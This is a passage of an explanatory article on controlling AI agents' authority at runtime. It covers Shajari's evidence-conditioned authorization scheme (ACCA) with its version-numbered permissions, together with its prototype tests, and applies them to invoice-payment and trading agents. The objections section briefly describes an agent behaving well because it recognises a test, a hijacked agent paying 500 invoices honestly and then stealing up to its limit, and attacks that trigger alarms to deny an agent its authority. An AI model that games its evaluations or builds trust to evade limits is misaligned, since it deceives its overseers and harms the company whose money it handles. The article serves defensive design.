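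*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes attaching the response to the permission itself. An owner who gives an agent permission to act also lists the kinds of change that leave the permission valid. Any other change suspends the permission before the next protected action, even if that action is within the agent's limits. For example, a company could allow new notes on invoice formats but not a new model. The gateway would then stop the first payment after two o'clock.

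The gateway needs a signal that the model has changed. If the provider installs a new model under the old name, neither the gateway nor the morning check will detect it. The company would have to get the provider to commit to announcing changes, or run a few fixed test invoices every hour and check whether the answers have changed. Another drawback is that suspending all payments at two in the morning makes suppliers wait until someone has tested the new model. Sending payments to a manager for approval would be a milder response.

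### How assurance can set an agent's permissions

In all four cases, the approach that finds the problem often cannot stop it. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) connects finding problems to stopping them. It adjusts an agent's permissions to what the current evidence supports, and an enforcement point checks each action against those permissions. Shajari illustrates this with a trading agent.

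The owner first sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may do under any conditions. In the paper's sample profile, the agent may trade three named shares in orders of up to $30,000, and a person must approve any order above $20,000. Raising the ceiling takes a separate decision by the owner or another authorised body, however good the test results are.

ACCA then selects the evidence that counts. An item has to be valid, meaning roughly that it is genuine and hasn't expired, and it has to be applicable, meaning that current conditions match those it was gathered for:

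evidence counts if valid(evidence, now) AND applicable(evidence, current conditions)

One sample item, E-17, applies only when the agent runs model M1, the market is at most moderately unsettled, and price data are no more than 30 seconds old. In a market crash, E-17 is still a genuine record of a sound test, but it no longer counts as evidence because it doesn't cover those conditions.

The remaining evidence supports claims about the agent. E-17 supports two claims, that the model is sound and that the trading strategy is sound. Seven other claims cover matters such as the price data, the broker's systems and the agent's use of its tools. In the sample profile, all nine must hold to support the combined claim that the agent can safely trade by itself.

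Finally, the owner's policy translates the supported claims into effective authority, which is what the agent may do at this moment:

effective authority = F(ceiling, current conditions, evidence that counts, supported claims, policy)

F stands for the policy's rules, which differ between owners, so the paper gives no single formula for F. The result can never exceed the ceiling and has several parts, including the permitted actions, the maximum order value, the need for human approval and whether the agent may trade with real money. The system can therefore withdraw one permission and leave the others. For example, an agent that can no longer trade by itself can still analyse shares and recommend orders. A policy can also respond directly to some conditions, such as by forbidding all orders while trading is halted.

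Each version of the effective authority has a number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. The number rises by one whenever the agent gains or loses permissions. It stays the same if ACCA re-evaluates the evidence and the permissions don't change.

The accounts agent might have a limit of 10,000 euros a week per supplier for payments without approval. The evidence from the forged-invoice tests would apply only to the model tested. When a new model replaces it, the policy could lower the limit to 1,000 euros until the new model passes the tests, and the gateway would enforce the lower limit from the next payment on.

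### An order between versions 41 and 42

In Shajari's main example, an order waits in a queue while the agent's authority changes. The paper gives no amounts, so suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000. At ten o'clock it requests an $8,000 order, which the system approves under version 41 and puts in the queue.

At 10:05, prices start to swing far outside the range that E-17 covers. E-17 no longer applies, so the claims about the model and the strategy lose their support, as does the combined claim. The policy cuts the limit to $1,000 and requires a person to approve each order. The version number rises to 42 because effective authority has changed, even though nobody has changed the policy or the agent.

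At 10:06, the program that sends orders to the broker takes the order from the queue. It compares the order's version number, 41, with the current one, 42, and rejects the order because the two differ. The agent may request the order again, but the system will check the new request under version 42, and $8,000 is over that version's limit.

A simple check of the limit at 10:06 would also have refused this order. Bhadane and colleagues concede the same about their own example, in which an insurer's agent approves a $4,800 claim and a new estimate then raises the loss above $5,000, the limit for approval without a senior reviewer. The version number makes more difference for an $800 order. A simple limit check would pass that order because it is below the new limit, but the outdated version number leads to a refusal, and the new request then needs a person's approval. A full check of every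 order just before sending would have the same effect, but the version number is a quick way to identify orders approved under old authority.

Using one version number for all of the agent's permissions also means that a change to any of them cancels every waiting order, including orders the change doesn't affect. If the market calms down and the agent gets its $10,000 limit back, the orders from version 41 stay cancelled because the number rises to 43 instead of returning to 41.

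It can also miss a change that concerns only one order. Suppose the compliance department gives the $8,000 order the clearance it needs, then withdraws that clearance. The agent's general limit is still $10,000, so the version stays at 41 and the order looks current. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

Both numbers work only until the action becomes final. The paper divides a payment into several events: the company creates the order, the company releases it to the bank's connection, the bank accepts it, and the ledger records it. Only the bank or broker can close the short gap between release and acceptance, by comparing the version in the same step in which it accepts the order. After irrevocable acceptance, a new version number can no longer stop the payment.

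### What the tests found

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program called AI Hedge Fund and tested it in six scripted scenarios.

| Scenario | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the ceiling | The agent requested an options trade and a type of trade that nobody had listed | The system refused both |
| New model | Another model replaced the one in the evidence | The agent's authority shrank |
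| Unfamiliar market | Conditions moved outside the evidence, then returned | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped; authority then returned, under version 3 |
| Two policies | The same evidence stopped counting under a cautious policy and a bolder one | The cautious policy allowed $1,000 and no live trading; the bolder one allowed $5,000 and live trading |
| Irrelevant change | Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Authority and version stayed the same |
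| Old approval | The agent presented an order from version 1 under version 2 | The gateway refused it before it reached the broker |

The results show that the parts work together as designed. The scenario with two policies also shows that two owners with identical test results can reasonably give an agent different authority, so a company still has to decide how much risk it accepts.

The tests provide little evidence of how well ACCA would protect a real company. The work is a preprint by one author, who designed the system, wrote the software and chose the scenarios. All the scenarios used one trading profile and a simulated broker. The last scenario presented the old order directly to the gateway, so no test included the queue from the main example. The test scripts also notified the system of each change, so the tests didn't measure how often monitoring would miss a change in practice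 or how long it would take to report one.

The prototype recalculated authority in about four millionths of a second, which Shajari measured using a separate configuration for computer security work. This figure excludes the time needed to gather the evidence, which would be most of the total. For example, retesting a model on forged invoices takes hours.

ACCA has also not been compared with a simpler system. A company could give each approval a short life and keep a manually written list of events that cancel it, such as a new model or a market crash. Shajari acknowledges that ACCA needs a trial against a well-built system of this kind, covering missed changes, lost work and maintenance effort. Until someone runs that trial, it is uncertain whether linking every permission to evidence is worth the extra work.

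### Five objections

ACCA responds only to changes that someone has linked to a permission. Suppose the company replaces the program that reads scanned invoices, and nobody has recorded that the forged-invoice tests depended on the old one. The tests continue to count, and the agent keeps its full authority. Shajari accepts that the prototype doesn't discover missing links, and leaves the problem to future research. The design blocks any consequential action that the owner hasn't listed, but this doesn't help when the agent takes a listed action under new conditions. The company could treat every unrecognised change as relevant, but this would cause many needless interruptions.

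Wrong evidence can also restore authority that the agent should not have. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Shajari admits that the design doesn't account for this. Shajari recommends using evidence from protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers, so that the agent can't judge its own fitness. Zhang and Zhang draw the stricter conclusion that the ceiling is the only secure limit if an agent can produce the evidence that widens its permissions. Suppose the accounts agent gets its full 10,000-euro limit back after 500 invoices without a complaint. A hijacked agent could pay 500 small invoices correctly and then steal up to the full limit. The company should therefore set the ceiling at an amount it could bear to lose.

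False evidence can also cause an agent to lose authority. Someone who wants to stop the company's payments could send invoices designed to set off its alarms, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. Shajari proposes acting at once on strong evidence, such as a failed cryptographic check, and seeking confirmation when the evidence is ambiguous. This is sensible, but the prototype doesn't test it, and a patient attacker may learn what counts as confirmation.

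Permissions may also switch back and forth. If volatility crosses the threshold 20 times in a day, the version number changes 20 times, and each change cancels the waiting orders. Shajari suggests hysteresis, making authority harder to regain than to lose. If the agent had to wait for 24 calm hours before regaining its higher limit, it could lose that limit at most about once a day, but it would work under the lower limit for longer. The tests don't cover this either.

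The last objection is that programs can't reliably observe or enforce some requirements. Shajari acknowledges that writing such a requirement into a profile doesn't protect anyone, and places many social and ethical requirements in this group. ACCA would therefore do little about the worsening advice unless people rated the answers, and it could react only as fast as the ratings came in.

### What each approach needs from the others

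Runtime enforcement needs people to review its rules. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* points out that a badly placed rule is a design failure even if the software executes it correctly. The review also has to cover the data the rules rely on. If a clerk can change a supplier's account number in the register after a single email, a gateway that relies on the register can send money to a fraudster.

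Continuous assurance needs something that can act on its findings. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which proposes its own way of tying an agent's authority to evidence, notes that assurance cases organise evidence into an argument but don't direct a system while it runs. For the company, the simplest link is a gateway setting that sends every payment to a manager. The program that checks versions should be able to turn this setting on at any hour without human involvement. Turning it off should require a person, because wrongly turning it off does more harm than wrongly turning it on.

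Point-in-time review needs a trigger, because reviews on a fixed schedule have to be much more frequent than the changes they are meant to catch. A review that starts when a change occurs can be infrequent and still timely. Continuous assurance can supply that trigger and identify which findings the change affects, as it did when the company tested a new model in October.

Some agents don't need all three approaches in full. If an agent only drafts emails and a clerk reads each one before sending it, the clerk replaces the gateway. An agent that runs for one week with a fixed model and no stored notes hardly needs continuous assurance. Every agent needs some review, because someone has to decide what it may do, though for a minor agent the review might take only an afternoon.

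The accounts agent moves money, runs for months and depends on a model that another company can change, so it needs all three approaches. If the company can't build everything at once, it should start with the review and the gateway, because it can't undo a stolen payment. The nightly comparison and the version check are easy enough to add before launch too. The full ACCA system can wait until the company has many agents whose permissions change too often for people to adjust by hand.
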